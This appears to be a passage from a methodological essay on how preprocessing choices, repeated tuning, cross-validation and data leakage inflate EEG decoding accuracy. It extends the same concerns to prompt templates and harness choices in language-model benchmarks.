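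Luck aside, the gain needs careful reading because the new accuracy covers only the acts that the decoder doesn't reject. Suppose the decoder is right in 80 acts out of 100, and rejecting 12 of the 100 raises its accuracy to 85%. It now gets about 75 of the remaining 88 acts right, so it would have been right about roughly five of the 12 it rejected. The player therefore gets fewer correct decisions per 100 attempts than before. That may be a good trade in a game, and Goncharenko and colleagues set their limits on rejection with the player's patience in mind. But the 85% isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of a decoder that classifies every act. The rejections were also concentrated in a few players, who would see the misfire animation much more often than the average suggests.

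### How far preprocessing can move the score

Goncharenko and colleagues changed one setting at a time on one data set, while Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of settings on six data sets in *Same Brain, Different Prediction*. They combined seven preprocessing choices with two options each into 2⁷, or 128, pipelines. The choices included a lower cut-off of 0.1 or 0.5 Hz, an upper cut-off of 30 or 45 Hz, and whether to reject bad epochs. They trained a small neural network called EEGNet on data from one pipeline and tested it on data from all 128. They also measured what they call the flip rate, which is how often the network's prediction for a trial differed from its prediction under a reference pipeline.

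| Data set | Task | Classes | Mean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI-IV-2a | Imagined movement | 4 | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| SEED-IV | Emotion | 4 | 31.9% | 35.8% |
| PhysionetMI | Imagined movement | 2 | 57.7% | 21.7% |
| Sleep-EDF | Sleep stage | 5 | 85.6% | 9.6% |
| Lee2019-ERP | P300 | 2 | 84.1% | 4.1% |
| BNCI2014-009 | P300 | 2 | 83.4% | 2.6% |

On BCI-IV-2a, a set of recordings from nine people who imagined moving different parts of the body, accuracy was 49.7% with the best pipeline and 25.7% with the worst. Guessing would give 25%. Almost all of the 24-point gap comes from epoch rejection, since turning it on or off changed accuracy by 20.9 points on average. The better 64 pipelines averaged 48.0%, which means that the other 64 averaged about 27.2%, a difference almost exactly equal to the effect of epoch rejection. An analyst who had already made that choice correctly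 could gain less than two more points by finding the best combination of the other settings.

The gap also doesn't measure what analysts gain by tuning, because Hou and colleagues did not retrain the network for each pipeline. An analyst who tries a new filter normally trains a new decoder on the filtered data, whereas this network was tested on data it had not been trained to handle. Hou and colleagues chose this design deliberately to find out whether a finished decoder would give the same answer if another laboratory processed the same trial differently, and it is sensible for that question.

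Two studies disagree about the lower cut-off, perhaps because only one retrained its classifiers. On one of the P300 sets, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz lowered the score of Hou and colleagues' network, which was not retrained, by 2.8 points. Goncharenko and colleagues refitted their classifiers and saw no effect between 0.2 and 1 Hz. A network trained on slow waves will perform worse when a filter removes them, even if a retrained one would have performed well without them.

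Only 2.6% and 4.1% of predictions flipped on the two P300 sets, but these low rates are weak evidence that the choices in *Raccoons vs Demons* hardly mattered. In the usual P300 speller, two of every twelve flashes are targets, so a decoder that always answered "non-target" would score 83.3%. If Hou and colleagues report plain accuracy on data of this kind, their network did barely better, at 83.4% and 84.1%. Even at the 2.6% rate, the number of flipped predictions would be about a sixth of the number of target trials. The results do suggest that P300 decoding is less sensitive to preprocessing than decoding of imagined movement, but not by as much as the flip rates imply.

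Flip rates are still useful for estimating how much a search could inflate a score by chance. In a two-class task, every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so the flip rate can stand in for the disagreement rate in the formula for the best of *K* configurations. For 20 equally good pipelines and 200 trials, that formula gives an inflation of about 1.5 points at a flip rate of 2.6%, and about 4.4 points at the 21.7% found for two-class imagined movement. Retraining would probably raise both figures, because training is itself partly random. The settings are thus likely to produce the most selection inflation in tasks where decoders are weakest, which are also where an analyst has most reason to keep searching.

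Hou and colleagues also provide some support for sweeping one setting at a time. Choosing the better option for each step in turn led to a pipeline within 2.5 percentage points of the best of the 128 on every data set. They attribute this to weak interactions between steps, which accounted for at most 0.2% of the total variance. Their total includes the average level of accuracy, however, which makes that percentage less informative than it seems. Interactions made up 0.6% of the variation between pipelines on BCI-IV-2a but 54% on SEED-IV. Step-by-step tuning worked on SEED-IV mainly because no combination of settings changed the accuracy much.

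### Accuracy that comes from eyes and muscles

Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, ran a larger search and retrained the decoder each time. They used a public collection of seven experiments with 40 participants and processed the recordings in 2,592 ways. This is a multiverse analysis, which means running all the reasonable configurations and reporting the whole spread of results. They trained EEGNet on whole epochs and a simpler classifier on each moment of the epoch.

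Most of their results are what an analyst might hope for. A lower cut-off of about 0.5 Hz beat smaller ones with both types of decoder. The simpler classifiers did best with an upper cut-off of only 6 Hz, consistent with a limit near 7 Hz for the P300 game. Unlike Hou and colleagues, they found strong interactions. For instance, removing a straight-line trend from each epoch made the choice of lower cut-off much less important, because both steps deal with slow drift. Sweeping the cut-off alone could therefore give different answers depending on whether trend removal was on.

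Their most important finding is that removing artifacts generally made decoding worse. An artifact is any part of the recording that doesn't come from the brain, such as the large voltages produced by blinks, eye movements and tense muscles. Standard methods subtract much of this activity or discard the epochs in which it is strongest, and each tended to lower accuracy. With EEGNet, accuracy on unprocessed recordings was well above the average across pipelines.

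The decoders had apparently learned to use eye and muscle activity as well as brain activity. In one experiment, the decoder had to tell whether a person was searching for a shape on the left or the right of the screen, and subtracting eye activity caused a particularly large drop in performance. People tend to glance towards what they are looking for, so the direction of their gaze reveals the answer. In another experiment, the decoder had to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses, and subtracting muscle activity caused the large drop.

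Subtraction can also remove some brain activity, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that the lost points came from artifacts. In *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, Zhang and Luck (2025) analysed the same seven experiments with a different decoder and found that cleaning made little difference in most of them. In the button-press experiment, correcting blinks and discarding noisy trials together raised accuracy slightly.

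Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Zhang and Luck subtracted only blinks, whereas Kessler and colleagues also subtracted eye movements and muscle activity. Zhang and Luck had already removed frequencies above 30 Hz, which removes much of the muscle noise. They also averaged accuracy over short windows, such as 200 to 275 milliseconds after the search display appeared, while EEGNet could use the whole 1.2-second epoch, including any later glance towards the target. The one experiment in which Zhang and Luck's cleaning lowered accuracy fits the artifact explanation well. The decoding task was to tell errors from correct responses, and the same laboratory had earlier found that people blink differently after making an error.

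Artifacts can carry information about the stimulus in some participants' data and not in others'. In *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing*, only some participants' eye movements depended on the orientation of the stimulus, even though the task called for a steady gaze. Removing the trials with these movements made the orientation harder to decode.

An analyst who tunes preprocessing for accuracy will therefore tend to leave artifacts in unintentionally. If subtracting eye activity is optional and that activity helps to separate the conditions, the analyst will end up keeping it. Volunteers in a new experiment will also glance towards the target, so the decoder will be just as accurate on fresh data, and the selection inflation will be zero. A held-out test set would reveal a filter band that scored well by chance, but it cannot reveal this problem.

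Whether it is a problem depends on what the accuracy is supposed to show. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of attempts to read language from brain signals, points out that the best pipeline for interpreting brain activity may not be the one that best separates the recorded conditions. In a game for healthy players, it hardly matters whether the decoder uses the brain or the eyes, as long as it picks the right demon. The same decoder would be a poor basis for a claim about how the brain directs attention, and it would be of little use to a paralysed patient who can't move their eyes.

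*Raccoons vs Demons* is probably a mild case. Its pipeline doesn't subtract eye or muscle activity, and players watching for a jumping animal may well move their eyes when it jumps. But all eight electrodes were on the top and back of the head, away from the eyes. Decimation to 14 Hz would have removed most muscle activity, which lies largely above 15 Hz, but not slow eye movements.

### Filters that move activity in time

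Filters can also raise a score by distorting the signal. Many EEG filters are zero-phase, meaning they calculate each new value from samples both before and after it. This keeps peaks where they were, but *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States* explains that it can also carry activity back to a time before the stimulus. A filter that uses only past samples avoids this but can shift or smear activity later in time.

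If a P300 follows targets but not other stimuli, a zero-phase filter with too high a lower cut-off will add a dip of the opposite sign before and after this slow wave. Kessler and colleagues put the cut-off at which this becomes a risk at around 0.3 Hz, which is below the one that gave them the best decoding. Since the dips appear only on target trials, a decoder could use the early one to distinguish targets from other stimuli before the brain has responded, and sometimes before the stimulus has appeared.

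Researchers knew about such distortion well before decoding became popular. Acunzo, Mackenzie and van Rossum (2012), in *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components*, showed with their own recordings that zero-phase high-pass filtering can bias the early part of a brain response enough to mislead an analyst. The key study for decoding is *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data* (van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort, 2021). Kessler and colleagues cite it as evidence that a decoder can appear to distinguish conditions before the stimulus. This false result arose when the high-pass cut-off was set high and the data were also baseline-corrected, a routine step that subtracts the average of a pre-stimulus period, without a more robust method of removing drift.

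The multiverse analysis by Kessler and colleagues contains the same kind of error. In some pipelines, the classifiers could tell the conditions apart before the event, most noticeably in the pipelines with the highest scores. A low upper cut-off and trend removal made such false decoding more likely, as did a high lower cut-off in some experiments. All three settings also improved the score for this type of classifier. This may be partly because the score added up the statistical evidence over every moment at which decoding was significantly better than chance. A filter that smears a response over a longer period produces more such moments. Zhang et al. (2024) describe the same conflict in conventional EEG analysis, where strong filters can greatly improve the signal-to-noise ratio while distorting the waveform.

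The distortion is sometimes too small to matter. The memory study *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* used a lower cut-off of 0.1 Hz, repeated all its analyses at 0.01 Hz because of this concern, and obtained nearly identical results. A filter can make a real difference between conditions appear at the wrong time, but it can't create a difference if the recording contains none. The claims at risk are therefore mainly those about when the brain processed something.

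For the same reason, new recordings do not reveal the error if the analyst filters them the same way. The filter will shift the activity by the same amount, and the decoder will reach the same accuracy. The error may appear only when the decoder has to work live. Suppose an analyst applies a zero-phase filter to the whole recording, then reports that a decoder can predict a button press from the preceding tenth of a second. Some of the information in that tenth of a second may have come from the press itself. A live system would not have that information, because it has to make its prediction before the press is recorded.

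## Why cross-validation alone does not protect the result

Eye movements and filter distortion raise a decoder's accuracy in ways that new recordings will reproduce. The gain from a lucky choice of settings won't carry over, but cross-validation can't be relied on to expose it. *I tried a bunch of things* (Hosseini, Powell and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this and describes the hope that cross-validation is enough as common in neuroscience.

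An analyst preprocesses the recordings, cross-validates a decoder and looks at the average accuracy. If it is disappointing, the analyst changes a filter band or drops an electrode and runs everything again on the same recordings, until the accuracy is good enough to publish. Each round keeps the training and test trials separate, but the analyst uses the test results to choose the next round's settings, and so gradually fits the preprocessing settings to the noise in the test trials.

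Hosseini and colleagues call this over-hyping, short for overfitting through hyperparameters, the settings that a person or a search program adjusts from outside the training process. These include filter settings, artifact rejection criteria, the choice of electrodes and the type of classifier. Over-hyping is hard to spot in a finished paper because the methods section normally describes only the final pipeline. In an informal survey of the field, Hosseini and colleagues rarely found that researchers had documented any precaution against it.

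### Two searches on shuffled labels

Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect on real EEG from 24 people who had watched rapid streams of letters and reported the one or two digits hidden among them. The decoder had to tell from the EEG whether a trial contained one digit or two. The researchers shuffled the labels within each person's data, which kept the noise of a real recording but ensured that no decoder could beat chance on fresh trials. They scored decoders by AUC, the probability that a decoder ranks a random trial of one kind above a random trial of the other, so chance is 0.5.

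In one simulation, they put 12 people in a tuning set and the other 12 in a lock box, data that nobody consults until every analysis choice is final. They tried 40 settings on the tuning set, combining four classifiers with ten strengths of regularisation (a limit on how closely a classifier fits its training data). For each setting, they trained the classifier at every moment of the trial, tested it at all the other moments, and averaged the cross-validated AUC over the whole grid of training and testing times. They then ran the best-scoring setting on the lock box, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with new shuffles and new groups of 12.

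The winning setting had a mean AUC of 0.516 on the tuning set and 0.500 on the lock box. The lock-box scores had a standard deviation of about 0.014, so picking the winner raised the score by a little over one standard deviation. Picking the best of 40 independent settings would have raised it by 2.16 standard deviations. The actual increase is about what the best of five independent settings would produce, which suggests that the 40 settings mostly shared the same noise.

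A small average can also hide a striking pattern. In one iteration reported by Hosseini and colleagues, the winning setting gave significant decoding long after the digit had left the screen. Memory researchers would normally take this as a sign that the brain was still holding the digit in memory, but the lock box showed no significant decoding. Because Hosseini and colleagues picked this iteration by hand, it shows that noise can produce such a pattern but not how often it does.

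The other simulation used a much more extensive search. The decoder received 64 numbers per trial, describing the strength of activity at different frequencies across the scalp, and a genetic algorithm searched for the best weights for them. In each generation, the program cross-validated ten candidate sets of weights on 85% of the trials, kept the best one and made ten slightly altered copies of it. Hosseini and colleagues ran this for 400 generations, 16 separate times. All 16 tuned results were significantly above chance. Each run also had a lock box containing the remaining 15% of the trials, and one of the 16 lock-box results was significant. With a 5% threshold, 16 tests on pure noise should give 0.8 false positives on average, so one significant result is consistent with chance.

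Each run scored about 4,000 sets of weights, far more than anyone would try by hand. The simulation is therefore better evidence about automated searches than about an analyst who tries a dozen filters.

A significance test can be as misleading as the accuracy itself. Hosseini and colleagues showed this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to estimate the scores expected by chance. For each of 1,000 shuffles, they retrained the decoder with the final weights but did not repeat the search for weights. The test therefore compared a score that had benefited from 400 generations of tuning with scores that had not. Repeating the whole search on every shuffle would have given a valid p-value, but it would have taken about a thousand times as much computing as one search.

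### The lock box and nested cross-validation

A lock box score is correct on average, however long the search was, if the analyst opens the box only once. If the score is disappointing and the analyst goes back to adjust the filter, the lock box becomes another tuning set. Hosseini and colleagues say the analyst should then refill it with new data rather than re-split the old data. They also want researchers to publish the lock box result beside the tuned one, and reviewers to accept that the lock box result will often be less impressive.

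The main drawback of holding out data for a final test is a less precise score. If an analyst has 200 trials and holds out 15% of them, the final score is based on 30 trials. At a true accuracy of 70%, its standard error is 8.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for all 200.

Nested cross-validation reduces this problem by using each part of the data as the lock box in turn. Suppose an analyst is choosing whether an EEG epoch should end 500, 600, 700 or 800 milliseconds after the event.

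1. Divide the recording into five parts and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate each of the four windows on the other parts: train on three, test on the fourth, rotate, and average.
3. Take the window with the highest average and train a decoder with it on all four parts.
4. Test that decoder on the part set aside, and write down its accuracy.
5. Go back to step 1 with a different part set aside. After all five have had their turn, average the five accuracies from step 4.

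Only the average from step 5 goes into the paper. Selection inflates the averages from step 2, but they serve only to choose the window. The procedure trains 85 decoders (17 in each of five rounds), whereas plain cross-validation of four windows trains 20.

The five rounds may well choose different windows, so the final average estimates the accuracy of the whole method of choosing a window by cross-validation and then training a decoder, rather than the accuracy of any particular window. To produce a decoder for use, the analyst runs the plain search on the entire recording. Nesting therefore changes the accuracy reported in the paper but not the window the analyst ends up with. If the window is itself the finding, as in a claim about when the brain responds, five different answers are hard to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues recommend a large lock box in such cases and when people do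 part of the tuning by hand.

Nested cross-validation tends to overestimate the error slightly, as does plain cross-validation of fixed settings. When Varma and Simon repeated their experiment on data with a real difference between the groups, nested cross-validation gave a mean error estimate of 35.3% for a support vector machine whose true error was 32.0%.

The amount of computation nested cross-validation requires can be an obstacle. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with five settings that can each take four values, which makes 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner parts, this requires training 51,210 models. Trying 100 random combinations instead reduces the number to 5,010. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which warned against reporting the best of 124 classifier variants, described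 nested cross-validation as too computationally demanding and too hard to interpret for routinely choosing the type of classifier along with its settings. More recently, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) did something similar, using five outer and five inner parts to choose among a large number of pipelines, specifically to avoid the winner's curse.

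### When plain cross-validation is good enough

Someone who only wants to pick a good classifier may not need nested cross-validation. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared plain and nested cross-validation on 115 two-class data sets. (Cawley also co-wrote the 2010 paper on over-fitting in model selection, so he takes the problem seriously.) They split each data set in half six times, chose a classifier on one half with each method, and tested both choices on the other half.

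With three strong types of classifier to choose from, the two approaches agreed in 71% of cases, against 33% for random picks. With all 12 types, they agreed in 62%, against 8%. Their disagreements made little difference to accuracy. Wainer and Cawley set a threshold for a negligible difference on each data set, based on the error of the nested estimate itself, and the actual differences averaged 0.4 percentage points below it. This comparison is somewhat generous, because gains and losses can cancel across the six splits but the threshold does not shrink in the same way. When they compared the splits one by one, the average difference was still below the threshold, by 0.2 points for the three strong types and 0.1 for all 12.

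Plain cross-validation picks well as long as it inflates every candidate's score by about the same amount. All 12 classifier types in the study had only one to three settings to tune. A classifier with dozens of settings gives the search more chances to score well by luck and can win for that reason alone. Even here, plain cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first on average while nested cross-validation ranked it third, and gradient boosting had one more setting than its two closest rivals. Wainer and Cawley therefore restrict their advice to practitioners who need a classifier for a particular problem, and exclude scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. They also accept that the plain score overestimates accuracy.

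An EEG analyst choosing among four epoch windows comes close to meeting these conditions, and can safely choose by plain cross-validation as long as the published accuracy is measured on data not used to make the choice. A search over a dozen preprocessing steps on a few hundred trials is much further from meeting them.

### What nesting leaves open

The inner loop accounts only for choices made inside it. Suppose the analyst ran some pilot analyses on the whole recording, noticed that windows ending before 500 milliseconds did badly, and left them off the list of candidates. That list then already reflects the trials later used as outer test data. Hosseini and colleagues name pilot tests as one way this happens. Rejecting bad electrodes by eye while watching the accuracy has the same effect. In principle the analyst could move such judgments inside the loop, but would then have to make them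 five times, each time without having seen the part set aside.

The nested procedure also stops protecting the result if the analyst sees a disappointing outer average, switches to another artifact threshold and runs everything again. The analyst is then tuning on the outer average, which becomes subject to the winner's curse like any other score used for tuning. Reporting only the outer parts that went well has the same effect.

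Even a nested estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single study. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, cross-validated decoders on half of each data set and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy on the held-out half. They used 31 decoding tasks based on brain scans, as well as magnetic recordings of brain activity and simulated data. The error bars typically extended more than 10 percentage points in each direction.

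That figure probably overstates the error of cross-validation somewhat, because the accuracy on the held-out half is noisy too. With 100 independent cases in each half and a true accuracy of 70%, the two accuracies would differ by up to 11 points in nine comparisons out of ten by chance alone. But even a standard error of 5 points is large compared with most gains from tuning. If the errors in different settings' scores are that large and have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 20 equally good settings will score about 3 points too high on average. Nested cross-validation removes this 3-point bias, but the standard error remains 5 points.

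Varoquaux and colleagues also found that, for the most common kind of decoder in their field, leaving the regularisation at the software's default value often gave better predictions than tuning it by nested cross-validation. Because the default is not tuned, it can't inflate the score. The default was not better in every case, and tuning helped more where decoding was easy or data were plentiful.

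### Dependent trials and data leakage

Nested cross-validation also assumes that the test trials are independent of the training trials, and EEG trials often aren't. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) examined this for passive brain–computer interfaces, which estimate a state such as mental workload while the user does something else. The study used three data sets with 74 participants in total, who performed easier and harder versions of a memory task in blocks lasting from 40 seconds to a few minutes. The classifiers had to identify the version from two-second windows of EEG.

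Their most elaborate classifier, which learns combinations of electrodes for many frequency bands, was 69.8% accurate on blocks from a different part of the experiment. Its accuracy rose to 81.8% with ordinary ten-part cross-validation, which ignores where blocks begin and end, and to 85.2% when the windows were shuffled first. A simpler classifier scored 67.4%, 72.7% and 74.6% under the same three tests. Larger training sets could explain part of the rise, but doubling the training data while keeping blocks separate had added only 3.9 points for the elaborate classifier and 1.7 for the simpler one.

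Schroeder and colleagues give the effect on the elaborate classifier as up to 30.4%. That figure is the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap between results on shuffled windows and results on their strictest test, which trained on only the first third of the data. The average gap was about 19 points.

How the data was split also changed which classifier looked better. When the two versions of the task were close in difficulty, the simpler classifier was significantly more accurate than the elaborate one in the strictest test, but ten-fold cross-validation reversed the order.

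The likely reason is that people get drowsy and electrodes shift during a session, so windows from the same block share traces of these changes as well as a label. A classifier can then score well by recognising the block. Schroeder and colleagues cite strong evidence for this from an earlier experiment by White and Power, who randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks and found that accuracy under ordinary cross-validation did not fall.

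Nested cross-validation would not help here. Schroeder and colleagues expect it would probably make matters worse, presumably because the inner loop would favour the settings that best recognise blocks. The remedy is to avoid splitting any block between training and test data in either loop, or any person's data if the decoder is meant for new people. As Baygin and colleagues put it, 600 EEG epochs from 30 people are still only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Readers often can't check how the data were split. In a review of workload studies cited by Schroeder and colleagues, 93% of studies named their cross-validation method but only 25% gave details of the split.

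This fault is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases enters the training of the model. Another common form is choosing features on the complete data set before cross-validation. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which researchers chose genes that way and got error rates close to zero on data with no real difference between the groups. In Varma and Simon's own experiment, tuning a single setting on such data lowered the apparent error much less. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* likewise found that putting feature selection inside the cross-validation loop matters more than putting parameter tuning there.

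In over-hyping, by contrast, information about the test trials enters through the analyst, who compares complete cross-validated results and keeps the best. Each decoder is still trained without any information from its own test trials. A single sound cross-validation with settings fixed beforehand gives an accuracy that is about right, whereas leakage makes the accuracy too high even in a single run.

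Some researchers use the word leakage for both faults. Baygin and colleagues, for instance, include repeated decisions based on one test set. But the two leave different evidence and need different repairs. A careful reader can find leakage in the code, but the final code doesn't show which settings the analyst tried and dropped. Repairing leakage also usually takes little extra computing, since keeping blocks or people whole requires about as much as splitting them. Repairing over-hyping requires measuring accuracy on trials that played no part in the search. Those trials have to come from other blocks or other people, because a lock box of random trials from the tuning blocks would contain the same traces of drowsiness and shifting electrodes.

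## Prompts, answer formats and harnesses in language-model benchmarks

People who run a language-model benchmark seldom train anything on it, so they have no blocks of trials to keep apart and no inner loop to set up. But they still have to choose how to present each question to the model, and they can look at the score before settling on a choice.

The prompt template is the fixed text around each question. It may contain a few worked examples, and in a multiple-choice test it sets the order and labels of the options. The reasoning budget limits how much the model may write before it answers. For longer tasks, such as repairing software, the evaluator also chooses the tools and the agent loop, a program that carries out the model's requests, returns the results and determines when to stop. The harness is the software that handles all this. Most of these choices have a counterpart in EEG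 decoding.

| Choice in EEG decoding | Counterpart in a language-model evaluation | What both do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter band, scaling | Prompt template, worked examples, option order | Change the form in which an item reaches the model |
| Epoch bounds | Limits on tokens, turns or time | Cut off whatever falls outside them |
| Decimation | Deleting or summarising earlier parts of a long conversation | Shrink the input |
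| Rejecting bad epochs | Leaving out questions or tasks | Change which items count |
| Type of classifier | Reasoning budget, tools, agent loop | Change what the system can do with an item |
| Threshold for refusing doubtful acts | Treatment of refusals and unreadable answers | Settle how to count items without a usable answer |

Limits and deletions in language-model benchmarks closely resemble those in EEG preprocessing. A token limit that is too low cuts off the answer, just as an epoch that ends too early cuts off the P300.

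The forking-paths critique is weaker when a prompt is part of a product. If a company ships a coding assistant with certain instructions, a test with those instructions measures what customers get, and a prompt that raises accuracy on fresh tasks has improved the product. In an experiment about the brain, a filter band is only part of the measurement, because the volunteer's brain is the same whichever band the analyst keeps. But a filter can also be part of a product, as in the raccoon game, where it ships with the decoder. And a prompt that someone writes for one benchmark and never uses again is only part of the measurement.

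Another difference is that the language model isn't retrained when the prompt changes, like the network that Hou and colleagues ran on 128 pipelines. A setting may therefore lower the score simply because it differs from the model's training data.

Evaluators also make some of these choices for reasons unrelated to the score. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmark tests, includes the banking tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. By default it gives the model a plain text search, which runs on any computer, instead of the original's full set of search tools. According to its documentation, the results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard. The substitution may well change the score, but it causes no selection inflation because nobody chose it for its effect on the score.

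### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured how far such choices can move a multiple-choice score. The study tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 3,679 four-option questions from the benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options, the model wrote an answer and a program read it. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the program calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, averaged over the option's tokens, and took the option with the highest average as the answer.

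Google's gemma4-31b came first with 88.0% under the reference configuration, which used lettered options in their original order and asked for a written answer. Across all 26 configurations, its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6%. A model's best and worst scores differed by 36 points on average, and four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration.

| Template | Best score of any model | Winner |
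|---|---|---|
| Letters, "Answer with the letter only" | 87.3–88.6% | gemma4-31b (all 6 orders) |
| Letters in brackets, "The correct option is" | 81.5–82.5% | gemma4-31b (all 6) |
| Letters, "Your choice" | 74.2–75.4% | gemma4-31b (4), qwen3-14b (2) |
| Digits, "Answer (1-4)" | 60.1–62.8% | qwen3-14b (all 6) |
| Likelihood scoring | 60.5–61.0% | llama3.3-70b (1), mixtral-8x7b (1) |

The rankings change mainly because some configurations lower nearly every model's score, but lower some models' scores much more than others. When the options have digits, qwen3-14b rises from sixth under the reference configuration to first, even though its score falls from 79.9% to about 62%. Similarly, mixtral-8x7b rises from eleventh to first under one form of likelihood scoring, even though its score falls from 62.9% to 60.5%.

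### How much a developer could gain

A developer who wants a high score will ignore the configurations that lower it, so selection inflation depends on how far the best score exceeds the reference score. Parupudi's results table lists both scores.

| Model | Reference | Best of 26 | Gain from picking the best | Loss under the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.6 | 57.4 |
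| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 80.4% | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 66.1% | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 60.8% | 6.1 | 15.2 |

For ten of the 12 models, the best configuration beats the reference by 1.5 points or less. The average gain is 1.4 points, compared with the average spread of 36 points.

With 3,679 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.5 points for gemma4-31b and 0.8 for llama3.2-3b. Even if the noise in all 26 scores were independent, picking the highest would inflate the result by no more than about two standard errors on average, or 1.1 points for gemma4-31b and 1.6 for llama3.2-3b. The 0.6 points that gemma4-31b gains could therefore be entirely luck, while most of the 6.1 points that llama3.2-3b gains are probably real.

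If every developer picked the best configuration for its own model, the leaderboard would hardly change. The top model would stay first, llama3.3-70b would drop from second to fourth, and mixtral-8x7b would overtake the model just above it.

An unfair comparison can mislead readers far more than picking the best of the 26. Someone who ran qwen3-14b under the reference configuration and gemma4-31b under its worst one could report that qwen3-14b leads by 49 points, although it trails by 8 when both use the reference. Testing on fresh questions would not expose this, because gemma4-31b would do just as badly on them under its worst configuration.

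### Are the 26 configurations equally defensible?

Parupudi argues that evaluators already use all of these configurations and none was designed to make a model fail. Both may be true, but a common configuration can still be a poor test of a particular model.

Only the reference template tells the model to answer with the letter alone. Parupudi describes another template as asking explicitly for the answer letter, but its text only asks the model to pick the best choice. The wording matters because the study allowed eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and marked an answer wrong if the program found no letter or digit in it. A model that begins "To find the right answer, we need to" runs out of tokens before answering. The released data record how often this happened, but the paper does not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of the drop under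 the digit template reflects worse answers.

Likelihood scoring changes the task as well as how answers are marked. The model sees the question without the options, so a question that begins "Which of the following" loses part of its meaning. The method also suits models that continue a text, whereas chat models have learned to write replies. Parupudi accepts that some readers will think likelihood scoring illegitimate for chat models and would drop those two configurations.

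The study concludes that the scoring method matters most, but switching to likelihood scoring also removed the answer options from the prompt. On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly under the reference configuration, 60% under every one of the six option orders, 40% under all four templates, and 31% under the reference and both likelihood configurations. A cleaner test would apply likelihood scoring to the four letters, with the options still in the prompt.

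The number of possible winners depends on which configurations a reader accepts. If likelihood scoring is excluded, only gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b ever come first. If the digit template is also excluded, gemma4-31b wins 16 of the remaining 18 configurations, and qwen3-14b wins the other two by 10 and 22 questions out of 3,679.

Parupudi also found that neighbouring models on the leaderboard are practically tied on the questions that both answer consistently, meaning always right or always wrong. Questions whose result depends on the configuration account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours. They were bound to account for most of it, because the consistent questions number only 72 to 336 per pair, or 2% to 9% of the total. If one configuration lowers a strong model's score to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, nearly every question the model can answer will count as inconsistent.

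### Typos, paraphrases and four MMLU prompts

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the questions themselves. They added typos or stray spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had a language model paraphrase the text. In a check by human annotators and a language model, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

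They report the drop from the original score to the worst version in each group of changes, and the gap between the worst and best versions. Subtracting the drop from the gap gives the best version's gain over the original. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks and all four groups, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points in the worst case and gained 0.4 in the best. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1 and gained 0.2. The most fragile model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11.5 and gained 1.3, and it lost 21.6 points from quotation marks and similar padding. As in Parupudi's study, the losses were much larger than the gains.

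Nobody would add typos to a benchmark to get a better score, so *Brittlebench* mostly measures how well a model copes with careless users rather than how far an evaluator's choices inflate a result. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but that figure includes any swap, even between two models a fraction of a point apart.

Romanou and colleagues also report that rewording can account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They split the variance of individual right and wrong answers, *Y*, into two parts:

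Var(Y) = Var over questions of the average result + average over questions of the variance between wordings

The second part can be large while the benchmark score barely changes. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 questions right under a random half of the wordings. All the variance then comes from wording, yet the model will score close to 50% with every wording because the changes on individual questions cancel out. Since each version ran only once, the second part also includes any randomness in the model's answers.

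Messing splits up the variance of the average score instead, which is closer to what a leaderboard reader needs. Leaving out the terms for judges, models and repeated runs, it is:

Var(score) = σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(items × prompts)/(N × V)

*N* is the number of questions and *V* is the number of prompts. The last term covers questions that suit one prompt better than another. Adding questions shrinks it but doesn't change the middle term, which is the effect of the prompt itself.

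On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the choice of prompt had little effect. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. All the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

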